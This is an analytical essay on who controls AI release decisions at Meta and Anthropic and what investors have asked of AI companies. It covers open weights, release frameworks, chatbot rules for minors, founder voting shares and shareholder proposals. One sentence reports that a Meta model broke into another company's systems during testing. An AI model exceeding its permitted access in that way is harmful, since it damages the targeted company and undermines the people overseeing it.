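In July 2017, about a week after Musk warned American governors about AI, someone asked Zuckerberg about such warnings during a live broadcast. He said he didn't understand people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios" and called them "pretty irresponsible". He argued that AI would make cars safer and diagnoses better, so slowing it down would lead to deaths. Musk replied that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was limited.

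By 2024 Zuckerberg was arguing for releasing model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights can run the model on their own computers, modify it and remove its safeguards. He wrote that openness would keep power from concentrating in a few companies, but he said on a podcast that a significant change in capabilities might make release unsafe, according to Fortune (2025). In his July 2025 letter *Personal Superintelligence*, he wrote that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly.

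Zuckerberg's fullest statement on AI risk is Meta's August 10, 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*. He lists biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control among the risks, but objects that AI developers' talk is "so filled with doom". He argues that because people want different things, no single AI could be good for everyone, however well engineers designed it. He thinks safety should come from many AI agents that each serve their own user, compete, and check one another. For example, a person with the only superintelligent lawyer could win cases they deserved to lose, but he thinks justice would be fairer than it is now if everyone had one.

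Mark Zuckerberg told Axios that centralization worried him more than "any of the specific risks others are talking about" (*Zuckerberg*, 2026). On this view, the most dangerous thing a developer can do is train a powerful model and keep it for itself.

The lawyer example works because a lawsuit has two sides and a judge, but a pandemic has neither. Suppose ten million people have a model that could help them make a biological weapon, and each has a one in ten million chance of trying and succeeding. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%, even if nearly all the others mean well. The others could help with defense, but a vaccine takes time. Zuckerberg proposes tighter control of dangerous materials and faster approval of medicines, which would help if governments did both in time. He also says developers should adjust if harmful examples emerge, but nobody can recall weights that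 people have already downloaded.

Platformer, a technology newsletter, objects that the essay treats safety as a question of who has power over AI rather than whether anyone can control it. Zuckerberg does address control, arguing that billions of users will reject agents that don't serve them, so widespread trust would show that developers had solved the control problem. But users can only reject flaws they notice, and billions of agents running on the same few models could share the same hidden flaw. Competition among agents would then provide much less protection than one would expect from their number.

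The essay expresses more concern about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better versions of themselves. Zuckerberg thinks any developer that refuses to devote substantial computing power to this will fall behind. He proposes that Meta devote enough to stay competitive, while using most of its computing power to serve people. How cautious Meta can be under this approach depends on what its rivals do.

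Fortune (2026) reported that Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, called for governments to arrange a pause instead. The essay appeared the same month as news that a Meta model had broken into another company's systems during testing.

### Opening, closing and reopening model weights

| Date | What Meta did with its models' weights |
|---|---|
| February 2023 | Gave the first Llama model to approved researchers; it leaked online within about a week |
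| July 2023 to April 2025 | Let the public download Llama 2, 3 and 4 under its own license |
| April 2026 | Kept the weights of a new model, Muse Spark, to itself |
| August 2026 | Announced open weights for a smaller model, Muse Glimmer, and promised them for a version of Muse Spark 1.2 |

In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers with links to the military had built a tool on an early Llama model. Meta said this broke its license and that the model was outdated. Both points were probably true, but Meta had no way to take the model back.

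It is hard to tell how much of the change in 2026 came from concern about safety. In 2024 Zuckerberg said Meta could afford to give models away because it didn't make its money by selling access to them. By 2026 it was planning to spend more than $115 billion a year, largely on AI, and had stronger commercial reasons to keep its best work private. In the August essay he said Meta was returning to open releases because the new laboratory was "up and running". That suggests the pause had at least as much to do with organization as with safety.

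### Who has the final say on a release

Meta published its first framework for catastrophic risk in February 2025, in line with commitments it had signed the previous May. The framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Under the framework, Meta would hold back a model that gave significant help toward a catastrophe until it had reduced the risk. It would stop developing a model that uniquely enabled a catastrophe if no safeguard could fix the problem.

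The second version, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, adds loss of control to the risks it covers and names the people responsible. The Chief AI Officer, currently Alexandr Wang, or the Director of Alignment and Risk, who works under him, can approve a model, reject it for now or ask for more tests, though another passage requires the Chief AI Officer's approval. Employees can report violations anonymously, but the reports go to these two people as well as to Meta's internal governance staff. The board has only general oversight of compliance.

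In the six-month case, the safety team would therefore take its request to the director and then to Wang. The framework gives Zuckerberg no formal role in the approval, but he hired Wang and can replace him.

In August, Zuckerberg promised a further check. He wrote that neither he nor anyone else should be "a sole decision-maker" on superintelligence, and that Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each model met them. Few controlling founders volunteer anything like this. But it is not clear that the directors could stop a release, and they owe their seats to Zuckerberg's votes. The arrangement could still matter, because replacing directors who objected to a dangerous model would attract a lot of attention.

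Meta has been less willing to accept checks that outsiders design. In July 2025 it refused to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act. Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code, and xAI accepted the safety chapter. The Act still applied to Meta, so its refusal doesn't show that it takes fewer precautions.

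In June 2026 Meta was the only major American developer that had not agreed to let the federal government review its models, according to *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026). Two months later Zuckerberg proposed that all leading developers give the government early versions of their models during training, so that officials could use them to protect critical systems without delaying releases.

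Zuckerberg took the same approach in September when Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown. He answered that each company already had the responsibility and incentive to move at a safe pace, ABC News reported in *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). Later that month, he said companies could pause on their own over safety concerns, according to Reuters' *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026).

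He gave the example of Meta's own AI agent, Muse, which he said the company had delayed for several months to work on safety and security. If that is right, it is the closest thing in Meta's record to the six-month case, and he didn't wait for rivals to do the same. The only account of the delay is his own, and he hasn't said what it cost or what the staff fixed. In the post, Zuckerberg (2026) called it "the right thing for people and for us". Many people won't use an agent that handles their private messages unless it is secure, so the delay was probably in shareholders' interest too. Outsiders can therefore learn little from it about whether he would delay a product to protect strangers at shareholders' expense.

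The post also relies on liability to keep developers careful, but because shareholders' liability is limited, that threat is weakest for the largest catastrophes.

A precaution that Zuckerberg adopts voluntarily is also one that he can drop. A signed code or a law would be harder to abandon.

### Chatbots and minors

Reuters revealed in August 2025 that Meta's internal rules let its chatbots "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". The rules, which were more than 200 pages long, also allowed a chatbot to describe a child's attractiveness, but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved them.

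Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. Meta spokesman Andy Stone called them erroneous and inconsistent with company policy. That description is odd because so many departments had approved the rules, although some of the people who signed off may not have read every example. The document didn't show whether Zuckerberg had seen it.

Internal messages that shed light on Zuckerberg's own role became public in January 2026, after New Mexico filed them in its child safety lawsuit against Meta. In early 2024, Meta's head of child safety policy objected to letting adults create romantic chatbots that posed as minors. According to notes of a February meeting, Zuckerberg wanted the rules for chatbots to be less restrictive than staff had proposed, and to emphasize choice and non-censorship. In March an employee wrote that colleagues had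 pushed hard for a control that would let parents turn the chatbots off, but that the leaders of the AI group had refused and said it was Zuckerberg's decision.

The state alleged that Zuckerberg had driven Meta to reject its safety staff's advice, leaving children exposed to sexual conversations. Stone replied that the state had picked documents selectively. He said the documents showed that Zuckerberg wanted to keep explicit chatbots away from younger users and to stop adults from creating romantic chatbots that portray minors.

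Both could be right, since Zuckerberg could have opposed explicit conversations with children and still refused to give parents an off switch. The filing contained no messages he wrote himself, so the evidence about the off switch is second-hand.

Meta later adopted much of what the staff had wanted. Within weeks of the Reuters story it said it was training its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers. In October 2025, about 19 months after the employee's message, it announced that parents would be able to turn off private chats with its AI characters. It suspended teenagers' access to the characters in January 2026, a few days before the messages became public.

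In March 2026, a jury in Santa Fe found that Meta had broken New Mexico's consumer protection law 75,000 times and set a penalty of $5,000 per violation, or $375 million in total. Meta said it worked hard to keep people safe and was open about how hard it is to remove bad actors, according to TheWrap's *Meta Found Liable in New Mexico Social Media Protections Case*. The verdict concerned harm to children on Meta's platforms generally, so it doesn't establish who rejected the parental controls.

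In August, New Mexico judge Bryan Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay another $567 million and adopt child safeguards, including restrictions on chatbots. He compared Meta's platforms to factories and the psychological harm to children to pollution (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026, *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*). He did not restrict endless scrolling because rivals also use it, and restricting only Meta would put it at a disadvantage. The order applies only in New Mexico and has no deadline, and Meta said it would appeal.

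Raúl Torrez, the state's attorney general, said the order directly bans romantic and sexualized chatbot conversations with minors. *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections* (Gioino, 2026) reports that he regretted the lack of such a ban in the other states' $17 billion settlement. (The two totals differ because news reports and the states describe the maximum payment differently.) The terms listed in *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General, 2026) include an independent auditor but don't mention chatbots. Nearly every state attorney general has since asked Congress for stronger online protections for minors, according to *State AGs Tell Congress $17B Meta Deal Didn't Go Far Enough* (Law360).

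Other shareholders probably wouldn't have forced a change either. At the May 2026 meeting, a proposal on data protection and AI chatbots got 6.6% of the vote, and one linking executives' pay to child safety got 3.4%, according to *Meta AGM Results*. If Zuckerberg cast all his votes against both, only about a fifth of the other votes supported the first and about a tenth the second. Some investors may have agreed with the aims but disliked the wording. But the same shareholders voted overwhelmingly against the dual-class structure, so they were willing to oppose him over their own rights.

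### How fast one person can turn the company

Meta's latest Llama models disappointed many developers in April 2025. By the end of June, Zuckerberg had agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI, hired its founder, Wang, and put him in charge of a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. He personally recruited many of its researchers, reportedly offering some more than $100 million. A hired chief executive could have proposed the same plan, but would have needed approval from a board that could refuse it, and probably couldn't have moved so quickly.

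The change also brought a different view of AI risk to the top of Meta's research. LeCun had called the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence "complete B.S." On November 22, 2026, Wang warned that humans might lose control of superintelligence. He wrote that it was hard to imagine keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement" and that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI (Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*).

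Zuckerberg hired Wang to help Meta catch up, more than a year before that warning. The hiring might still turn out to have made the company more careful.

A controlling founder can correct a mistake quickly. Meta's leaders needed only weeks to change the chatbot rules once they wanted to. But a founder can remove a safeguard just as quickly. In January 2025 Zuckerberg announced the end of Meta's American fact-checking program, which the company had spent eight years building, and said he wanted to restore free expression.

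Investors and regulators could not easily have predicted these changes from what Zuckerberg said. Anyone who read his July 2024 case for open weights would have been surprised that Muse Spark was closed, and anyone who then expected lasting caution would have been wrong by August 2026. He didn't break a promise, because he had reserved the right to change course each time. Such reservations are sensible when nobody knows what the next model will be able to do, but they give outsiders little to hold him to.

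Wang's formal authority over releases has the same weakness. If he refused to approve a model because he feared losing control of it, Zuckerberg could accept the delay, persuade him to reconsider or replace him. The independent directors could object under the new arrangement, but Zuckerberg would still decide whether they kept their seats.

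## Anthropic's founders and their majority vote

Anthropic's founders have a majority of the general votes, but they did not choose most of its directors. They are closer than Musk or Zuckerberg to the kind of founder that supporters of founder control have in mind, because they say AI is gravely dangerous and have turned down business to limit the danger. In September 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive, put the chance of a very bad outcome at 25%. In the example of the $40 billion delay, a founder who believed that would make a net financial gain if six months of testing removed about a ninth of the risk.

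### Five classes of stock

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its November listing, sets out five classes of common stock:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and others | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F | A company that the seven co-founders own (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
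| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | "Certain limited matters" | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

The founders hold more than 50.1% of the votes because each also owns about 1.4% of the company in Class A stock. If all seven vote the same way, this stock adds roughly five points or more.

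A majority of the founders has to agree on how to vote the Class F share. If they cannot, its votes split in the same proportions as the public's, according to Lichtenberg. If 70% of the public's votes favored a proposal, for example, 70% of the Class F votes would too, and the public would in effect decide. Zuckerberg and Musk never have to persuade anyone in this way. Amodei does, but he and his sister Daniela, who is president and chairs the board, need only two of the other five founders for a majority.

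The Class F share has no fixed end date, but it lapses once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. If only three were left, two of them could presumably direct 50.1% of the votes. The sunset that critics propose would instead let other shareholders decide after a set number of years whether the share continues. Once the share has lapsed, the board will divide into three groups serving three-year terms, according to Reuters reporting cited in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. That slows a hostile buyer, but it would equally slow shareholders who wanted more caution.

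Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their stock. If they all do, each will own about 0.28% of the company, and the seven together about 2%. They would still have all the Class F votes. A stake that small does little to discourage self-dealing, but it also means the founders would lose less money by acting on conscience. The $40 billion delay would cost each of them about $110 million instead of $570 million.

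Amodei may keep influence over stock that goes to charity. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Amodei votes two charities' shares under proxies that the charities cannot revoke.

### Who would decide on a delay

In the six-month case, the safety team's request would go to Amodei. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, describes the rules. The chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to do about it. The board and the trust must both approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risk that other companies' AI already poses. Holding a model back requires no such approval, so Amodei could grant the six months. What happened next would depend on who objected:

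| Who wants to hold the model back | Who wants to release it | Probable outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei and the trust's directors | Public shareholders | Anthropic holds it back |
| Amodei and the other founders | The trust's directors | The directors can order the release or dismiss Amodei, unless the founders find a way to overrule the trust |
| The trust's directors | Amodei and the other founders | The directors can forbid the release, with the same exception |
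| Public shareholders | Amodei and the trust's directors | Anthropic releases it |

The founders' majority does not protect Amodei from the board in the way that Zuckerberg's protects him. It fills only the minority of seats that the trust doesn't control. (Sharma notes that one of the trust's own seats needs additional approval, so the trust's majority is not quite as free as it looks.)

Public shareholders lose whenever the founders and the trust agree. Anthropic warns them that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a vote. They could try to enforce the trust's terms in court, but only as a group that has held at least 10% of the ordinary voting power for a year before the lawsuit and keeps it throughout. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) puts the company's value at about $1 trillion, so that stake could be worth nearly $100 billion.

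Much therefore depends on the trustees, who serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. In late October there were four trustees and one empty seat: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organization; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. Anthropic lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise the trust should have, and the original trustees included Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher. None of the four has made a career in AI safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the trust looks like a body for good governance, not for AI safety. Its members may still be good judges of evidence that others bring them, but they would depend heavily on Anthropic's staff to explain it.

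### Whether the founders can overrule the trust

Before the listing, investors could get rid of the trust because a large enough majority of stockholders could amend it without the trustees' consent. Fried and Reiter (2026) call this power a "kill switch" in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*. Anthropic had not published the size of that majority, though its advisers said it would rise over time. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, loops (2026) found no such power in the company's charter in early October and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement.

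Mowshowitz reads the new filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees vote with them. On the cover page, Anthropic says only that the employees' votes cover "certain limited matters". Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had reported in September that the employees' stock would provide tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. Both descriptions fit Mowshowitz's reading, but neither confirms it.

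If he is right, the founders' majority protects the trust from investors but also weakens it. Public shareholders can no longer abolish the trust without the founders' votes, assuming the Class F share counts toward the total. But the founders can bypass the trust, which they could not do with a tenth of the stock. They would do so when the trust's directors think the founders have misjudged a risk, which is when a check on them matters.

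The employees would then decide whether the check worked. Many of them own stock, and Fried and Reiter cite an argument that such employees will care more about profit than about a company's mission. Anthropic's staff could be an exception, because its stance on safety has attracted many people to the company. That may be changing, since Nolan describes an acrimonious split between the company and the safety movement that helped create it. Employees also work for the founders, so they are not well placed to judge a dispute between the founders and the trust.

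### Cash, computing contracts and revenue targets

Sharma suggests that before approving a launch, a board should ask what a 90-day delay would do to the company's cash, its customers and its staff's pay. Anthropic looks able to afford even a longer one. By Mowshowitz's account it had $131 billion on hand, and its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion. If a six-month delay cost it half its revenue, it would lose about $17 billion, or 13% of that cash. (Half is an invented figure and probably too high, because most customers would go on using the older models.)

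However, Anthropic has also committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power over the coming years, and it needs fast-growing revenue to pay for it. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, which Anthropic blacked out of the published contracts. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how long a delay would have to be to put that money at risk.

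Another contract makes it a little easier for Anthropic to wait. Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of notes instead of cash as rent for its chips. Interest, normally 9% a year, is added to the debt every quarter. If Anthropic had drawn the full amount, six months of interest would add about $1.9 billion to its debt but require no cash at the time.

Google's Class N stock has no votes, so a founders' majority does not weaken Google's position as a lender and supplier. Roberto Tallarita made the general point about OpenAI in 2023, writing that because AI needs so much cash, even creative governance "will struggle to tame the profit motive" (quoted in Fried and Reiter). In the podcast episode *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, Frazier (2026) discussed the new filing with Tallarita as an experiment in corporate governance.

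### Two refusals before the founders had extra votes

The founders got their majority very recently. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes. In September the company was still asking shareholders to approve the plan, according to the same publication's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Anthropic's two best-known acts of caution came months before the founders had this majority.

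In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop contract terms that barred the use of its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld that designation in September, although a court in California had found a parallel one unconstitutional. The contract was worth up to $200 million, which is not much for a company that had raised $30 billion that February. The designation was a greater threat than losing the contract, because it could drive away customers who do government work.

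In April Anthropic released its Mythos model only to selected organizations, because the model was so good at finding software flaws that attackers could have used it to break into important systems. This is much closer to the six-month case, because Anthropic had a finished model that many customers would have paid for and kept it from most of them. If Anthropic was short of computing power at the time, it gave up less revenue than it seems.

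Each founder then owned slightly less than 2% of the company. In April the founders held two of the seven board seats, and Daniela Amodei's was one of four that the trust filled. Investors had the kill switch, but there is no public sign that anyone tried to use it. So the founders did not need a majority of the votes to make either decision.

A supporter of founder control could answer that Anthropic was still private. Its investors had chosen a company with a stated safety mission, and there was no public share price to fall the next morning. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* says that without extra votes, the founders' combined stake would give them only a limited voice once public shareholders arrived. That is true of shareholder votes, but the trust would still have elected most of the board. The founders' majority therefore adds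 protection mainly if investors would otherwise have dismantled the trust or pushed through some other change against the board's wishes.

Investors do not seem to have minded the refusals much. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation could lead some to discount the stock, particularly if something like the Pentagon dispute drew attention to it. Yet the company's value rose from $380 billion in February to about $1 trillion after the listing. Rapid revenue growth probably explains most of that rise, and nobody can say what the value would have been without the dispute.

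A reputation for safety may also help Anthropic sell Claude to large companies. If so, both refusals were partly in shareholders' interest, which makes them weaker evidence, as it did for the delay that Zuckerberg described at Meta. That same February, Anthropic also relaxed its promise to pause work on models it classed as dangerous. Fried and Reiter note that it would no longer pause if a competitor had released a comparable or better model.

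### What Anthropic told investors about danger

In its prospectus, Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and tells investors that its assessments may lead it to delay a model, restrict access to it or withhold it from general use. These warnings affect what shareholders can fairly complain about later. People who bought the stock after reading them arguably agreed to pay for the safety of strangers, unlike the investors in Goshen and Hamdani's theory.

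Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks the filing plays down the danger. He says it mentions existential risk only briefly, treats getting AI to behave as intended like a fairly ordinary problem, and understates how much Anthropic would give up for safety. He also says the core of the business plan is recursive self-improvement, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. In his reading, the company will slow down only if the rest of the industry does.

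A prospectus is weak evidence of what founders believe. Lawyers write it to sell stock and avoid lawsuits, so they would probably promise few sacrifices even if the founders intended large ones. The plan to pursue recursive self-improvement is harder to dismiss as legal caution. Many people who fear losing control of AI worry about recursive self-improvement more than anything else, and the founders' votes protect the plan from shareholders just as they would protect a delay. Amodei may believe that Anthropic can do it more safely than anyone else, but we would expect an overconfident founder to believe that too.

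### Ben & Jerry's risk

Fried and Reiter were writing in May 2026, when the trust was Anthropic's only unusual check on investors. Critics usually expect people in the trustees' position to do too little, because the company needs investors' money. Fried and Reiter worry that they might do too much, and defeat their own purpose as well as hurting investors. (Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes they discuss.)

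Their main example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, Unilever agreed to give it a separate board, controlled by independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. For about two decades the two sides settled their disagreements in private. Then in July 2021 the directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, several American states sold their Unilever securities, and Unilever lost more in market value than Ben & Jerry's was worth. In 2022, against the directors' wishes, Unilever gave the licensee what it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently.

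Fried and Reiter count the OpenAI board's attempt to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023 as a second failure of this kind. They think the kill switch makes such a failure much less likely at Anthropic, because it gives the trust's directors a reason to act reasonably. They doubt that investors would use the switch if humanity were really in danger, because they would probably agree with the directors or fear the public's reaction.

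Two failures among three companies is a tiny sample, and a dispute over an ice cream license has little in common with a judgment about a dangerous model. But the argument applies to founders as well as to trustees. If the Class F share lets the founders block the kill switch, investors have lost the safeguard that Fried and Reiter found most reassuring. Unlike the trustees, the founders own stock, which gives them some reason to avoid pointless losses, but that reason will weaken as they give the stock away.

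In the six-month case, the outcome would be self-defeating if impatient engineers left, finished a similar model elsewhere and tested it less. Fried and Reiter expect the fear of such departures to restrain the people who control OpenAI. They also argue that safeguards at one or two companies do little good if competitors rush to take up whatever those companies abandon. Anthropic's employees lose their Class E stock if they join a rival, but the stock carries no claim on profits, so it gives them little reason to stay.

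## What institutional investors have asked of AI companies

Institutional investors, such as pension funds and fund managers, invest other people's money. The largest of them own shares in nearly every listed company, so in theory they have more financial reason than a founder to want the six-month delay. But they have mostly asked AI companies to publish more about data, human rights and energy use.

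### Five ways to put pressure on a company

Investors usually start with private meetings and move to stronger tools if those fail.

| Tool | Company without a controlling founder | Company with one |
|---|---|---|
| Private meetings | Managers have some reason to listen, since the same investors elect the board | The founder can ignore the request |
| Published expectations | Managers learn how the investor is likely to vote | The founder learns the same, but those votes cannot decide anything |
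| Shareholder proposals | Mostly advisory, but directors who ignore a majority may lose their seats | The founder can defeat them |
| Votes against directors | Investors can replace the board, which can replace the chief executive | The founder can re-elect the board |
| Selling, or refusing to buy | A lower share price can cost managers their jobs | A lower share price makes it more expensive to raise money and pay staff in stock, but the founder stays |

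None of these tools suits the six-month case very well. American rules generally stop a company from telling only a few investors about an unpublished problem that would move its share price, unless they agree to keep it secret. Investors also must submit a proposal about five months before the annual meeting, so the model would often be on sale before anyone voted. Investors could more realistically ask for a permanent arrangement, such as a board committee that sees the test results before every release.

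### Norway's oil fund and a coalition with $11 trillion

Norges Bank Investment Management runs Norway's oil fund, which is worth about $2 trillion and owns roughly 1.5% of the world's listed shares. *Responsible artificial intelligence* (2023), by its chief executive, Tangen, and its head of governance, Smith Ihenacho, sets out what the fund manager expects of companies. The fund manager wants boards to answer for how their companies develop and use AI, and independent auditors to check AI systems regularly. Tangen and Smith Ihenacho also want international safety standards, because they think these would benefit a diversified investor.

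The fund wants companies to apply additional controls to AI that could pose "particularly severe risks". Of the investor campaigns described here, this comes closest to a demand about catastrophic risk. The fund doesn't define a severe risk or explain what a company should do if the controls don't work, so a developer could plausibly claim to meet the expectation and still refuse the six months. Legal & General, a British fund manager, and Federated Hermes EOS, which talks to companies on behalf of pension funds, have also published expectations about board responsibility and openness on AI.

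By 2026 the Norwegian fund was enthusiastic about using AI in its own work. Tangen (2026) told Norway's parliament in May that he considered AI the most important development taking place. In its strategy for 2026 to 2028, the fund describes itself as "all-in" on AI and aims to halve manual processes, according to European Pensions' *NBIM ‘all-in on AI’ as it publishes updated strategy*.

The largest joint campaign is run by a coalition that the World Benchmarking Alliance, a nonprofit that ranks companies on their social impact, started in 2022. The alliance's *Plugging the AI transparency gap* (2025) reports that the coalition had 64 investors with $11.3 trillion in assets by November 2025. The investors first asked 44 technology companies to publish ethical principles for AI, and 19 did so within about a year and a half. Some companies said privately that the investors had prompted or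 sped up the decision. Others might have published principles anyway, since many companies outside the campaign were doing so.

In 2024 the coalition began asking for more, including evidence that companies follow their principles and assess how AI affects human rights. Of the 76 companies it contacted over three years, 52 replied and 31 agreed to meet. Progress on the harder requests has been slow. A later analysis by the alliance found that 38% of major technology companies published AI principles but none published the results of a human rights assessment, according to Sustainable Investor's *News in Brief*.

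Among the five largest technology companies, only Microsoft was talking to the coalition in late 2025. Alphabet and Meta had a poor record of responding, but so did Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, which have no controlling founder. Some companies, including chipmakers, argued that AI systems for end users were not central to their business. Company size seems to explain the poor response better than founder control does. The coalition's members would need many other shareholders to join them before they could threaten a giant company's directors.

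### Votes at Microsoft, Amazon and Apple

No founder can block a proposal at these three companies, so the results show what investors choose when their votes count.

| Company and year | What the proposal asked for | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Apple, 2024 | A report on its use of AI and its ethical guidelines | 37.5% |
| Microsoft, 2025 | A review of whether it prevents customers from using its AI and cloud services to violate human rights | 26.3% |
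| Amazon, 2026 | A report on how AI and data centers affect its climate targets | 18.4% |
| Microsoft, 2025 | A report on its oversight of the data that its AI uses | 13.4% |
| Microsoft, 2025 | A report on AI tools for oil and gas production | 8.8% |
| Microsoft, 2025 | A report on censorship by generative AI | 0.7% |
| Amazon, 2026 | An advisory council on AI with a focus on workers | 0.001% |

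The Microsoft figures come from the company's official results, and the Amazon figures come from Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026). Glass Lewis is one of the two main proxy advisers, which recommend how investors should vote.

Average support for AI proposals at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026. But investors may not have changed their minds much in the past year. Support for the climate proposal at Amazon fell only from 20.1% to 18.4%, and a proposal about AI training data got almost the same support at Alphabet and Meta as it had the year before. Much of the latest fall in the average therefore seems to come from new proposals that few investors supported.

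Founder control also makes less difference to how other shareholders vote than the raw figures suggest. The climate proposal received only 7.4% at Alphabet and 6.9% at Meta. If the founders cast all their votes against it, however, it had the support of at least 16% or so of the other votes at Alphabet and 18% at Meta, much as at Amazon. (Proposals to give every share one vote were different, because most outside investors at both companies supported them and only the founders' votes defeated them.)

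Microsoft's human rights proposal shows what a large minority can achieve. In August 2025 the *Guardian* reported that Israeli military intelligence was using Microsoft's cloud for surveillance of Palestinian civilians. GeekWire reports that Microsoft confirmed some of this and cut off the intelligence unit's access to certain services in September. By the time shareholders voted in December, the press and protesters had already obtained the main concession. Of the proxy advisers, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) supported the proposal and Glass Lewis opposed it. An investment adviser affiliated with the Anti-Defamation League campaigned against the proposal, describing it as part of a boycott movement.

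In June 2026 Microsoft published a summary of its second review, which the proposal's sponsors called inadequate. They have put a similar proposal on the ballot for December 8, 2026. Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026) says the sponsors now hold more than $300 million of Microsoft stock, up from $80 million the year before. That is still far less than 0.1% of the company. A co-sponsor of a similar request at Palantir, whose founders control the votes, says 56% of the votes from outside investors supported it.

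Investors could also vote against Microsoft's directors, but few did. In December 2025 every director won at least 91.5% of the vote, and the chief executive, Satya Nadella, won 93.5%. Glass Lewis adopted a policy in 2025 that lets it oppose directors over AI if poor oversight has caused material harm to shareholders. The policy therefore applies only after the harm has happened, and it doesn't cover harm that falls entirely on other people.

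### Data, climate and jobs, but not catastrophe

None of the proposals in the table is about whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or escape human control, and none calls for a delay. Glass Lewis describes other proposals since 2024 about discrimination, deepfakes and the effects of AI advertising on human rights. One at Walmart was about jobs. Military use of Microsoft's AI could kill people, but the proposal about it concerned customers misusing the company's products, not Microsoft losing control of a model.

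A 2026 shareholder proposal at Alphabet would have made the board's audit committee formally responsible for overseeing AI, which could have included catastrophic risk. It received only 3.7% of the vote. Glass Lewis thinks that investors are reluctant to overrule a board unless a proposal's sponsor identifies a clear problem and a sensible remedy, and that they may have worried about overloading audit committees. Alphabet's founders could have defeated the proposal on their own, but few other shareholders supported it either.

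The rules on shareholder proposals partly explain why investors don't ask for more. Companies can exclude proposals that interfere with ordinary business decisions, such as when to release a product, so sponsors tend to ask for a report. Sponsors also have to persuade people who want a return. According to PRI's *Report on AI Data Usage Oversight at Microsoft Corporation*, the sponsor of the data proposal argued that better data ethics could reduce regulatory risk and attract customers, and that Microsoft's place in the AI "arms race" was at stake. An investor could support that argument and oppose a six-month delay for the same reason.

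But investors have not voted for less caution either. The AI censorship proposal, which suggested that Microsoft's content rules were too strict, got less than 1% of the vote. The votes at Microsoft and Amazon have left managers largely free to decide how careful to be.

### Objections to the SpaceX listing

Investors have more influence before a company lists, because it still needs to sell them shares. Three public pension officials tried to use that influence in May 2026. Levine, DiNapoli and Frost (2026), in *Letter to SpaceX re*, wrote on behalf of funds in New York and California with more than $1 trillion in assets. They made six demands:

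1. One vote per share, or an end to the extra votes within seven years.
2. No rule that makes the removal of the chief executive or chair depend on that person's own consent.
3. A board with a majority of independent directors, independent committees, and different people as chair and chief executive.
4. No mandatory arbitration, which would keep shareholders' claims out of court and prevent them from suing as a group.
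5. No rule that a shareholder must own 3% of the company to sue its directors on the company's behalf.
6. Approval by independent directors and outside shareholders for major deals with Musk's other companies.

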